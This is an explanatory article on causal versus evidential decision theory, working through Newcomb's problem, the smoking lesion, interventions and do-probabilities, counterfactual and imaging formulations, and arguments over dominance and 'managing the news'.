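# Acting and predicting in decision theory: the principles of intervention and opportunism

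## What is the difference between bringing something about and predicting it?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the outcome. Most versions rank the agent's options by how good their outcomes would be and how likely those outcomes are. Philosophers have disagreed for half a century about what "likely" should mean here, because an act can bring an outcome about, or it can be a sign that the outcome is coming anyway.

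The usual example is a barometer. When air pressure drops, the needle falls and a storm often follows, so a low reading is a good reason to take a coat. But moving the needle back up doesn't prevent the storm, because the drop in pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Philosophers call such a factor a common cause. It makes two events correlated even though neither causes the other.

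An experimenter can test whether the barometer's dial drives the weather or only predicts it by setting the dial by hand to a randomly chosen position. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, the correlation between dial and weather should then disappear, whereas it would persist if the dial drove the weather. The choice needs to be random because an experimenter who looked up the air pressure first and moved the dial to match would find that it still predicted storms. Woodward (2007) rules out a related method, changing the reading by changing the pressure itself. That would change the weather too, so it would not show whether the dial affects it. A proper intervention comes from outside the usual causes of the thing it changes.

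Human choices have causes too, so a choice can be evidence of something it does not affect. The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a case as a guest in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and any child of his will die of it too. T did not have the gene, which also brings a leaning towards scholarship. The man is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be rather happier as an academic. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball because a taste for graduate school would suggest that S is his father. The man's choice gives him, and anyone watching him, a reason to revise their opinion about who his father is, but it cannot change who his father is.

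### Expected utility

A probability, in this literature, is usually a degree of belief: a number between 0 and 1 for how confident the agent is that something is true. The conditional probability of S given A, written P(S | A), is the agent's confidence in S on the supposition that A is true. It equals P(S and A) divided by P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and add up the results:

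EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S.

The probabilities have to depend on the act somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. She forgets that studying changes her chances. If passing is worth 100 to her, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises the probability of a pass from 0.4 to 0.9, then studying has an expected utility of 80 and not studying has one of 40.

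The obvious candidate for P(S if A) is the conditional probability P(S | A), which reflects the evidence A provides about S, whether A influences S or the two have a common cause. It works for the student because her studying is both a cause and a sign of passing. But suppose a coin of unknown bias has just landed heads. Heads on the next toss is now more probable because the first result is some evidence that the coin favours heads, even though the first toss doesn't influence the second.

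### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which this difference matters, and Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is measured in dollars.

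| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With conditional probabilities, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, which is $799,000 less.

Within each column, however, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. Suppose the closed box is full with probability q, which is the same for both acts because neither can change the contents. One box is then worth $1,000,000 × q and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so the difference is $1,000 whatever q is. An option dominates another if it does better in every state, as taking both boxes does here.

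Whether taking both boxes dominates depends on how the columns are defined. Nozick considered relabelling them "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect". Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and taking one pays $1,000,000 or $0, so neither choice is better in both columns. But once the prediction has been made, the agent's choice determines whether it is correct, whereas the choice does not influence what is in the box. Nozick held that dominance reasoning is sound when acts do not influence the states, even if they affect our judgment about which state obtains.

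The two calculations can also conflict when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If its accuracy is p, the conditional calculation values one box at $1,000,000 × p and both at $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000, so it favours one box whenever p exceeds 50.05%. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general condition. The calculations conflict whenever the average of the agent's confidence that the prediction is right given that it takes one box and its confidence that the prediction is right given that it takes both exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If an agent needed money so badly that $1,000 was worth a fifth as much to it as $1,000,000, the threshold would be 60%.

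Lewis also argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it, and that there need not be a predictor. In his version, two people sit in separate rooms, each with a visible $1,000 to take or leave, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. If the two think sufficiently alike, each one's choice serves as a prediction of the other's, and each faces Newcomb's problem. This is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two people who each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but who both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do.

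The textbook chapter *Intervention* draws the original problem as a graph in which the agent's character is a common cause of the choice and the prediction. The barometer case has the same structure, with air pressure in place of character, the needle in place of the choice, and the weather in place of the million.

In Gardner's column, Nozick tallied the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* received from readers who tried to resolve the puzzle. Of these, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the rest thought the set-up was impossible or inconsistent, and five recommended cheating.

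Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational agent maximises expected utility conditional on its acts, and an agent who follows it takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent maximises expected utility calculated from what its acts would cause, and an agent who follows it takes both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew this contrast in 1978. They called the evidential quantity "value", meaning value as news, and the causal one "utility".

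### Two principles

The several versions of CDT use different formulas, but Lewis suggested in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988) that their proponents share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. That idea has two parts, which are easy to confuse.

Under the *principle of intervention*, an agent evaluates an option as if something from outside had set it, so everything that is not an effect of the act keeps the probability it had.

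Under the *principle of opportunism*, an agent should choose the option whose causal consequences are best in the situation as it stands, regardless of what the choice reveals about that situation.

"Intervention" and "opportunism" name two commitments that causal decision theorists usually hold together. "Opportunism" here is unrelated to the economists' term for self-seeking by deceit. Comparing the "causal consequences" of two options means comparing how things would go if the agent took one with how they would go if it took the other. These outcomes can include things the act did not cause. For example, a two-boxer who finds the closed box full goes home with $1,001,000, although taking both boxes did not cause the million to be there.

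In Newcomb's problem, the agent applies the two principles in sequence. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the million being there. To evaluate each act by the principle of intervention, it imagines that a coin toss moved its hand, much as the experimenter's randomising device set the dial. A movement caused by a coin toss would be no evidence about the agent's character, and so none about the forecast. The probability of the million therefore stays at 0.5 for both acts, which gives taking one box an expected value of $500,000 and taking both an expected value of $501,000. The agent then needs the principle of opportunism to get from these values to the act of picking up both boxes.

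An opportunist might seem able to do without the figures, since both boxes pay more whatever the closed one holds. That is a peculiarity of the example. Add a rule that anyone who takes both boxes owes $5,000 if the closed one was full. Taking both now pays $1,000 more than taking one if the box is empty and $4,000 less if it is full. "Choose what is best in the situation as it stands" is no help to an agent who does not know which situation that is. It needs weights, and the principle of intervention supplies them: the same q for both acts, with both boxes ahead if q is below 0.2. (The column-by-column argument has critics even where it applies. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to the dominance principle behind it, and then defend taking both boxes on other grounds.)

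An agent can hold either principle without the other. Suppose an agent resolved last week, before the predictor examined anyone, to take only one box. Many causal decision theorists would approve of the resolution, since it makes the million more likely, but would call it irrational to carry it out once the predictor has finished. The agent might accept all their figures, agree that taking both boxes would bring in another $1,000, and still keep its resolution. Such an agent evaluates its options by the principle of intervention but rejects the principle of opportunism.

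In the $5,000 rule, the value of q depends on what the agent expects itself to do, because expecting to take one box is a reason to expect the million. With a 90% predictor, q falls below 0.2 only if the agent gives itself less than a 12.5% chance of taking one box. So orthodox CDT recommends both boxes to an agent who is nearly sure it will take both, and one box to an agent who is less sure. Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, wants a causal theory without this dependence, in which agents heed news that an act would make things worse but ignore news about how good things were beforehand. This theory keeps the opportunist's indifference to good news about what is already settled, but it lets the act count as evidence about its own effects, which the principle of intervention forbids.

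Even EDT's formula is compatible with the principle of intervention. If the agent regards its options as interventions, the million has the same probability conditional on either option, so maximising conditional expected utility leads the agent to take both boxes. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, has two concerns about this reconciliation. One is that when the agent already has evidence about something downstream of its choice, an intervention need not be probabilistically independent of everything it does not affect.

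## How does an agent work out what its act would cause?

A choice between boxes obviously cannot change what is already in them, but in most decisions it is harder to tell what an act would cause. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine knows that the people who take it differ in many ways from those who don't, and that only some of these differences are effects of taking it. To apply the principle of intervention, she has to know which probabilities her act would change. Statisticians and computer scientists calculate this with graphs and equations, while the philosophers who founded CDT used sentences of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". The two approaches mostly give the same answers.

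### Graphs and equations

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The descendants of X are the variables reachable from X by following arrows forwards. The graphs discussed here are acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

A graph shows which variables depend on which, and structural equations specify how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3, if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. Meat on the grill cooks to the level of the flame, where 1 is rare and 3 is well done. Unlike an ordinary equation, a structural equation has a direction, with the effect on the left and its causes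 on the right.

Suppose the knob is at 3 and the meat would come out well done, but the cook sets the flame to 1 by some means that bypasses the controls. To work out the effect, we replace the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1" and leave every other equation alone. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level is still 3, because its equation doesn't include the flame. On the graph, this replacement erases the arrows that point into the flame, so the change spreads to the meat but not back to the knob.

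The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x). Unlike the conditional probability P(Y | X = x), P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if something sets X to x from outside. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, holds that a rational agent should calculate expected utility with do-probabilities:

EU(x) = Σ P(y | do(X = x)) × U(y)

An agent who used P(y | x) instead would avoid doctors, since people who visit doctors are more likely to be seriously ill.

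The deletion rule assumes that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy when it concerns equations and modularity when it concerns graphs. The assumption would fail if, for example, forcing people to smoke caused them stress that voluntary smokers don't experience, and that stress made them ill. The equation for illness would then change along with the equation for smoking, and the rule would give the wrong answer.

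### The smoking lesion

In the standard fictional example, smoking is harmless. A genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and this common cause accounts for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer. A 1983 dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory*, already listed the case among the well-known problems for decision theory as "Fisher's smoking gene problem".

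Suppose 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. The agent values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. The graph has one arrow from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, turns cases like this into equations with error terms. An error term, written ε, has nothing to do with mistakes: it stands for everything that helps to determine a variable and that the model leaves out. If each ε is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, these equations reproduce the percentages:

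- Lesion: G = 1 if ε_G is below 0.2, and otherwise G = 0.
- Smoking: A = 1 if ε_A is below 0.8 for someone with the lesion, or below 0.2 for someone without it. Otherwise A = 0.
- Cancer: Y = 1 if ε_Y is below 0.5 for someone with the lesion, or below 0.05 for someone without it. Otherwise Y = 0.
- Utility: U = 10A − 100Y.

In Sjölander's framework, an agent is one complete set of error terms. For example, a woman with ε_G = 0.6, ε_A = 0.1 and ε_Y = 0.3 has no lesion, smokes, does not get cancer, and has a utility of 10. An intervention that stops her smoking replaces her equation for A with A = 0 and leaves her error terms unchanged. She still has no lesion and no cancer, but her utility falls to 0. Setting A to 1 would have changed nothing, because she smokes anyway.

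The error terms have to be independent. If poverty drove some people to smoke and also gave them cancer, it would be part of both ε_A and ε_Y, and the two terms would be correlated. Poverty would then need its own variable, with arrows to smoking and cancer.

With independent error terms, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, given its parents:

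P(G, A, Y) = P(G) × P(A | G) × P(Y | G, A)

An intervention on smoking removes the factor for smoking, because the lesion no longer influences whether the person smokes:

P(G, Y | do(A = a)) = P(G) × P(Y | G, A = a)

This is the truncated product formula. The general version, given in Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, multiplies together the probability of each variable given its parents, leaving out the variables that the intervention sets, and assigns zero to any combination in which those variables have other values. Conditioning on the act instead gives P(G | A = a) × P(Y | G, A = a), which differs only in the weight on the lesion. Someone who learns that a person smokes should raise the probability of the lesion from 20% to 50%, whereas making the person smoke leaves it at 20%.

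In a population of 1,000, 160 people smoke and have the lesion, and another 160 smoke but don't have it. Of these 320 smokers, 80 with the lesion and 8 without it get cancer, which is 88 people, or 27.5%. Of the 680 non-smokers, 40 have the lesion, and 20 + 32 = 52 get cancer, about 7.6%. If something made all 1,000 smoke, 200 of them would have the lesion and 100 + 40 = 140 would get cancer, or 14%. The figure would also be 14% if something stopped them all from smoking.

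| | P(cancer) by conditioning | EDT's expected utility | P(cancer) by intervention | CDT's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 27.5% | −17.5 | 14% | −4 |
| Don't smoke | about 7.6% | about −7.6 | 14% | −14 |

An evidential agent abstains and a causal agent smokes. The evidential agent abstains only if it doesn't know whether it has the lesion. After a reliable genetic test, its choice would no longer be evidence about the lesion, so it would smoke too.

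CDT counts any health risks that an act causes. Suppose smoking did add h percentage points to everyone's risk of cancer. The graph would gain an arrow from smoking to cancer, and P(cancer | do(smoke)) would be 14% plus h points. A causal agent would smoke only if h were below 10, since smoking is worth 10 and each point of added risk subtracts 1. Smokers' cancer rate would be about 20 + h points higher than non-smokers', but only the h points would affect the decision.

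Graphs also reveal troublesome correlations that don't come from a common cause. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, imagines a planet where one gene causes shortness and a tendency to smoke, and another causes shortness and lung cancer. The two genes are independent in the population and become correlated only among people whose height is known. Muggsy knows that he is short. If he abstains from smoking, that is some evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, which makes it more likely that the cancer gene explains his height. Smoking would be evidence against his having the cancer gene, so EDT gives him a reason to smoke, even though he would dislike it and it would not protect him from cancer. Cutting the arrow into smoking removes that reason, because smoking that is set from outside is no evidence about his genes.

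### Adding a variable instead of deleting an equation

An agent can get the same probabilities without deleting anything. Stern, following Meek and Glymour, adds a variable for the intervention itself, with an arrow to smoking and no arrow from the lesion. The probability of cancer given "I intervene to smoke" is then an ordinary conditional probability, equal to 14%. So even EDT's formula favours smoking if the agent's options are interventions, though this leaves open whether human choices are interventions.

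The statistician Philip Dawid uses a variable, F, to mark the regime, meaning whether anyone is manipulating the system. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020), F has three values for a treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't. F = 1 means that the decision-maker gives the treatment, F = 0 means that she withholds it, and F = ∅ means that she lets matters take their usual course. F has no probability distribution, because the decision-maker picks its value.

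The causal assumptions then become statements about what stays the same from one regime to another. In the simplest case, the probability of the outcome given the treatment is the same in all three regimes, so the decision-maker can use the observed frequencies directly. This assumption fails in the lesion example, where 27.5% of smokers get cancer when people are left alone, but 14% would if everyone had to smoke. Two weaker assumptions still hold. The lesion is equally common in every regime, and the probability of cancer given whether a person smokes and whether they have the lesion doesn't change between regimes. Together they give 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%.

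This approach is attractive partly because it states its causal assumptions openly. Dawid puts all the causal content in the statements of what stays the same, and does not read an arrow between two ordinary variables as a claim that one causes the other. He calls the resulting probabilities hypothetical rather than counterfactual, because no option is contrary to fact before the agent has chosen.

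Wang and colleagues borrow an example to show why the distinction matters. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss. You say heads and lose. Beforehand, the two guesses were equally good, but given what happened, you would have been $10,000 better off saying tails. An agent deciding what to say can use only the first comparison.

### The philosophers' formulas

In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to Lewis that expected utility should use the probabilities of conditionals in place of conditional probabilities. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked the idea out. Writing A □→ O for "if I were to do A, O would happen", their formula is

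U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

where V(O) is the value of the outcome. In the smoking case, the agent is 14% confident that it would get cancer if it smoked, and 14% confident that it would get cancer if it didn't, so smoking comes out ahead by 10.

This formula fails when there is no fact about what would happen. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes a terrible bet in which you pay $100 for a ticket that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Some philosophers think that if nobody tosses the coin, neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true. Someone who is sure that neither is true gives both "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" a probability of zero. The sum is then zero, so taking the bet looks as good as declining it.

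Lewis avoided the difficulty with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts, and it may specify chances where there are no definite outcomes. Writing C(K) for the agent's confidence in K, Lewis's formula is

U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(A and K)

On any hypothesis that treats the coin as fair, the bet is worth −$99.50. The smoking case needs two hypotheses. On both, smoking doesn't affect the agent's chance of cancer, which is 50% on the first hypothesis (probability 0.2) and 5% on the second (probability 0.8). Smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 on the first and 10 − 5 = 5 on the second, so its expected value is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 5 = −4. Abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × (−5) = −14. An evidential agent would replace C(K) with C(K | A), which is 0.5 for each hypothesis if it smokes, and would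 therefore value smoking at −17.5.

The hypotheses must not include anything that the act influences, because C(K) is the same for every act. The student who reasoned that exam revision was pointless broke this rule by using "I will pass" and "I will fail" as dependency hypotheses. Brian Skyrms, another founder of CDT, built the restriction into his definition of the hypotheses, which fully describe the factors outside the agent's influence. He uses ordinary conditional probabilities for everything else.

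Even Lewis's version assumes that there is a fact about what the chances would be. James Joyce doubted this. He asked what chance the extra child would have of becoming a dentist if you had one more child than you ever will. Joyce's version of CDT uses *imaging*, an operation on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Imaging on an act moves the probability of each world where the agent does not perform the act to the most similar worlds where the agent does. Conditioning instead discards the worlds where the agent does not perform the act and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

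| | Smokes | Doesn't smoke | After conditioning on smoking | After imaging on smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, cancer | 8% | 2% | 25% | 10% |
| Lesion, no cancer | 8% | 2% | 25% | 10% |
| No lesion, cancer | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4% |
| No lesion, no cancer | 15.2% | 60.8% | 47.5% | 76% |

In each row, imaging moves the non-smokers' probability to the smokers with the same lesion and cancer status. The two cancer rows total 27.5% after conditioning and 14% after imaging.

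"Causal" has a particular sense in all these theories. Suppose a rock is on its way to a window that you want broken. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, but it would make no difference to whether the window breaks. Gallow argues that CDT is about whether an act makes a difference to the outcome, so you should save yourself the effort of throwing.

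### Why the counterfactuals must not backtrack

Imaging depends on which worlds count as most similar, and Gibbard and Harper's formula depends on which counterfactuals the agent accepts. Suppose someone took both boxes from a perfect predictor and went home with $1,000. Gallow points out that two opposite claims about her both make sense. One is that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. The other is that the closed box was empty, so if she had taken it alone, she would have got nothing. We reach the first claim by *backtracking*, which means reasoning from a different act to different causes of that act.

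CDT needs the second kind of claim. A woman who thinks "if I were to abstain, it would be because I didn't have the lesion" is backtracking. She might therefore put her chance of cancer at 27.5% if she smokes and 7.6% if she abstains. Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives −17.5 for smoking and −7.6 for abstaining, so she reaches the evidential answer, which is to abstain, even though she has followed CDT to the letter.

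In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst (2013) argues that this can happen even on a standard account of counterfactuals, where "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the nearest possible worlds where A holds. Suppose the predictor is reliable, meaning it is right in all the worlds near ours. Then the nearest world in which the agent takes one box is one where the predictor foresaw this and supplied the million. If the million is worth 100 and the thousand is worth 10, the formula values taking one box at 100 and taking both at 10. Dorst adds that counterfactual dependence is not always causal. If I went to the zoo today, it would have been true last year that I was a year away from going, but my visit would not have caused anything last year.

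Lewis can set the zoo example aside, because his dependency hypotheses cover only events distinct from the choice, and having been a year away from a visit is not distinct from the visit. The predictor is harder to set aside. The usual answer is to stipulate that the relevant counterfactuals hold fixed everything except the choice and what it influences. This gives the two-boxing verdict, but the agent must then know what its choice influences before it can tell which counterfactuals to accept. Lewis hoped to explain influence in terms of counterfactuals, which works only if ordinary counterfactuals, on their standard reading, already avoid backtracking.

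Structural equations don't raise this problem in the same form. Once the equation for the act is removed, the model doesn't allow any inference from the act to its causes. Pearl sees a further advantage in the method's not relying on similarity between worlds, which different people might judge differently. But the modeller has to supply the causal knowledge at the start, by deciding which variables go into which equation. Backtracking also isn't a fallacy in itself, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2023) gives it its own formal treatment. It is a way to work out what would have had to be different for the act to be different, whereas CDT requires working out what the act would cause.

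### When the versions agree

Gallow sets out conditions under which the philosophers' formulas give the same numbers. Gibbard and Harper's formula agrees with Lewis's if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, and if an outcome consists of an act and a state that together settle everything the agent cares about. Joyce's agrees with Lewis's if there is always a fact about what the chances would be, if imaging follows those chances, and if the agent has no evidence about the future beyond what the present chances reflect. A reliable crystal ball would violate that last condition, and the formulas can give different numbers when the agent has such foreknowledge.

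Huber connects these formulas with the deletion rule. In an acyclic causal model, the background factors determine everything else, so each setting of them corresponds to a single world. An intervention moves the probability of that world to the world that solves the altered equations for the same background factors. This is imaging, except that the equations, rather than a judgment of similarity, determine which world receives the probability. Each row of the table above shows such a move.

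Huber also claims that imaging is a form of conditioning. Ordinarily, someone who conditions on "I smoke" considers only worlds in which all the equations hold and nobody intervenes. Huber also includes worlds where some equation fails. An agent can then condition on the stronger proposition that everything is as it would be if an intervention had made the agent smoke, which gives a 14% probability of cancer. Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a kind of EDT in which the agent conditions on its total evidence, including the fact that it brings about the act itself.

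Huber calls the mathematics simple, but the equality holds only if the background factors are as probable given the intervention as they were before. This condition is the principle of intervention, stated as a constraint on the agent's opinions. An evidential decision theorist who thinks her decision to smoke is a symptom of the lesion will not accept that the condition describes her evidence. Huber's result also assumes a single causal model, and Huber notes that an agent unsure which model is true needs a more general theory.

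### Separating the theory from the agent's beliefs

The formulas so far use the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A causal agent in the smoking case who mistakenly believes that smoking causes cancer might abstain, and it would then miss out on the enjoyment because of its belief rather than its decision theory. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without separating the effects of the theory from those of the agent's beliefs, or specifying what "better" means. He adds two variables to the model. D is the decision theory an agent follows, and M is its subjective model of the world, which may differ from the true equations. EDT and CDT then become rules for getting from M to an act.

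Sjölander also proposes a third rule, *personal decision theory*. He takes EDT and CDT to maximise averages over a population, whereas a personal decision theorist maximises its own expected utility, given its particular error terms. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking. On Sjölander's reading, causal agents with correct models all smoke, because smoking is better on average, and 40% of them regret it. Personal decision theorists with correct models each choose the option that is better for them.

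To compare the theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow the same one, perhaps through education. He scores each theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility in the population if an intervention made everyone follow d. He assumes that agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise, and that the theory affects their utility only through their acts. Under these assumptions, he proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other on this measure, and that CDT does at least as well as EDT.

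The first assumption is far more demanding for the personal decision theorist than for the others. A causal agent has to be right about averages, while a personal agent has to be right about its own error terms. These determine the outcome of every act, so the agent knows exactly what each act would cause. In the coin-guessing example, it would know how the coin was going to land. An agent with this knowledge naturally can't be beaten. It is also unclear whether CDT uses population averages at all. The C(K) in Lewis's formula is the agent's own confidence, and a person who knows that she lacks the lesion should put her risk of cancer at 5%, whatever the figure for the population. Sjölander suspects that some authors have always understood CDT in this personal way, though he found no clear statement of it.

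Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows, because the theory then directly affects what is in the box. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast if the policy-maker made everyone follow CDT instead of EDT. Assuming the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box, Sjölander shows that CDT does better than EDT only if Δ is smaller than the thousand divided by the million, or 0.1%. If the predictor looks only at traits that a change of theory would not alter, such as age and education, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If it can detect the theory itself to any appreciable degree, EDT does better. A causal decision theorist can accept both results and still take both boxes, because the policy-maker intervenes on the theory, while the agent facing the boxes chooses an act.

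## Why should only causal consequences count?

An evidential decision theorist can accept that taking both boxes would earn an extra $1,000 and still take only one. Someone who thinks this is a mistake has to explain why an agent should ignore the evidence its choice provides, as the principle of opportunism requires. Defenders of the principle usually begin with the dominance argument.

### Dominance and the friend behind the boxes

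Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by James Joyce that has no boxes. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. On Friday he predicted your answer. He put $1,000,000 in your account if he thought you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he thought you would accept. The argument for accepting has three premises:

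- Nothing you do on Monday can change what he deposited on Friday.
- Whatever he deposited, you will be $1,000 richer if you accept than if you refuse.
- If one act turns out better than another in every state, and your acts don't influence which state obtains, you should prefer that act.

An evidentialist can grant the first two premises and reject the third, Nozick's view of dominance. That view requires only that the states be causally independent of the acts, whereas evidential decision theorists, as Greene notes, require evidential independence. Accepting the $1,000 is evidence that the psychologist deposited nothing, so an evidentialist thinks the argument doesn't apply. The third premise is the principle of opportunism applied to a special case, and it needs support.

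Nozick tried to supply a reason with a story, which Neal (2026) retells in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The back of the closed box is open, and a friend of yours is sitting behind it. She can see whether the million is there, but she isn't allowed to speak. She hopes you will take both boxes if she sees the million, and hopes so even more if the box is empty, since otherwise you will go home with nothing. So you know she would advise you to take both, even though she can't tell you. She wants what you want and knows more than you do, so it seems odd to go against her advice.

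The evidentialist's best answer is that your friend, unlike you, has already seen the contents, so your choice can't tell her anything about them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in a 2014 book defending EDT, made this reply to a similar argument by John Pollock. In Pollock's story, the predictor relies on a gene, and you can take a test to find out which variant you have. You would take both boxes after either result, so Pollock concluded that you should take both without the test. As Neal reports, Ahmed answered that the test changes the problem, because your act is a sign of what is in the box only until you know the result. Assuming that this change doesn't matter would beg the question against EDT.

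### Managing the news

Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it implies that an evidential agent would buy some strange things. In the lesion example, abstaining was worth about −7.6 to the evidential agent. After a genetic test, it would smoke whatever the result, which is worth −4 on average. It would therefore pay up to about 3.6 units for a test whose result wouldn't affect its choice, even if it placed no value on the knowledge itself. Neal thinks paying for such a test is clearly irrational.

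In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent would turn down free information. Suppose it thinks the million is as likely to be there as not, and after the prediction it gets an unexpected chance to look inside the box. Looking and then taking both boxes is worth an expected $501,000, while taking one box without looking is worth an expected $900,000 if the predictor is 90% accurate.

Lewis objected that EDT recommends "managing the news", choosing acts because they would be good news even when they do nothing to cause the good outcome. Neal asks us to suppose we notice that people who make sensible decisions get cancer more often than people who make foolish ones, perhaps because some gene affects both reasoning and health. It would be bizarre to start making foolish decisions in order to stay well.

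Evidentialists often respond to the lesion example with the "tickle defence", which says that a smoker's craving already tells her about the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it. Neal changes the example so that everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Cravings then no longer indicate who has the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence, objected that a common cause could not affect rational people's choice of rule, since they would all use the correct one. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about the correct rule for decades. An evidentialist could still accept the variant and abstain, but would then have to explain why smoking seemed so obviously right in the original.

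### Leaving a system alone

All these examples involve something that influences both the act and the outcome. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT also has trouble with ordinary decisions where there is no such common cause. Your computer works well but occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about computers, so you should leave it alone. Vassend thinks two claims justify this decision:

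- Leaving the computer alone won't affect how likely it is to work.
- Tinkering with it will make it less likely to work.

Vassend's simplest example is a system with two parts, U and X, each with two settings. The system works when the settings match. U influences X, so X usually adjusts to match U. Vassend doesn't give exact probabilities, but suppose that U is equally likely to be in either setting and that X matches it 90% of the time. The system then works 90% of the time if you leave it alone, but only 50% of the time if you force X into one setting, because X no longer responds to U.

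Vassend's version of CDT can express both claims. Forcing X removes the arrow from U to X, while leaving the system alone changes neither the graph nor the probabilities. Leaving the system alone corresponds to Dawid's regime in which things take their usual course.

In EDT, however, the agent has a single set of probabilities, so its overall confidence that the system will work must be an average of its confidence given each act, weighted by how likely it is to perform that act. Suppose it gives a probability of 10% to forcing X into the first setting, 10% to forcing it into the second, and 80% to leaving it alone. Its overall confidence is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. Leaving the system alone raises this to 90%, so the first claim is false. If the agent instead believes that leaving the system alone makes no difference, its overall confidence must be a weighted average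 of its confidence given each way of interfering, so the two can't both make things worse.

The proof has a gap. Vassend wants it to cover agents who assign no probabilities to their own acts, and so assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to the acts would fit their other opinions. But one assignment that would fit makes it certain that the agent will leave the system alone, and then both claims can be true. The contradiction arises only if the agent gives interfering some chance, however small, which is reasonable to assume about someone who is still deciding.

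A more serious limitation is that the evidential agent still makes the right decision, because 90% is better than 50%. Vassend objects to how it reaches that decision. If your computer has frozen about once every three weeks, it is natural to be about two-thirds confident that it won't freeze next week, but an evidential agent who might tinker with it has to be less confident. This seems a minor drawback. Nobody tinkered with the computer while you observed it, so the agent can treat two-thirds as the probability that it will work *given* that nobody interferes.

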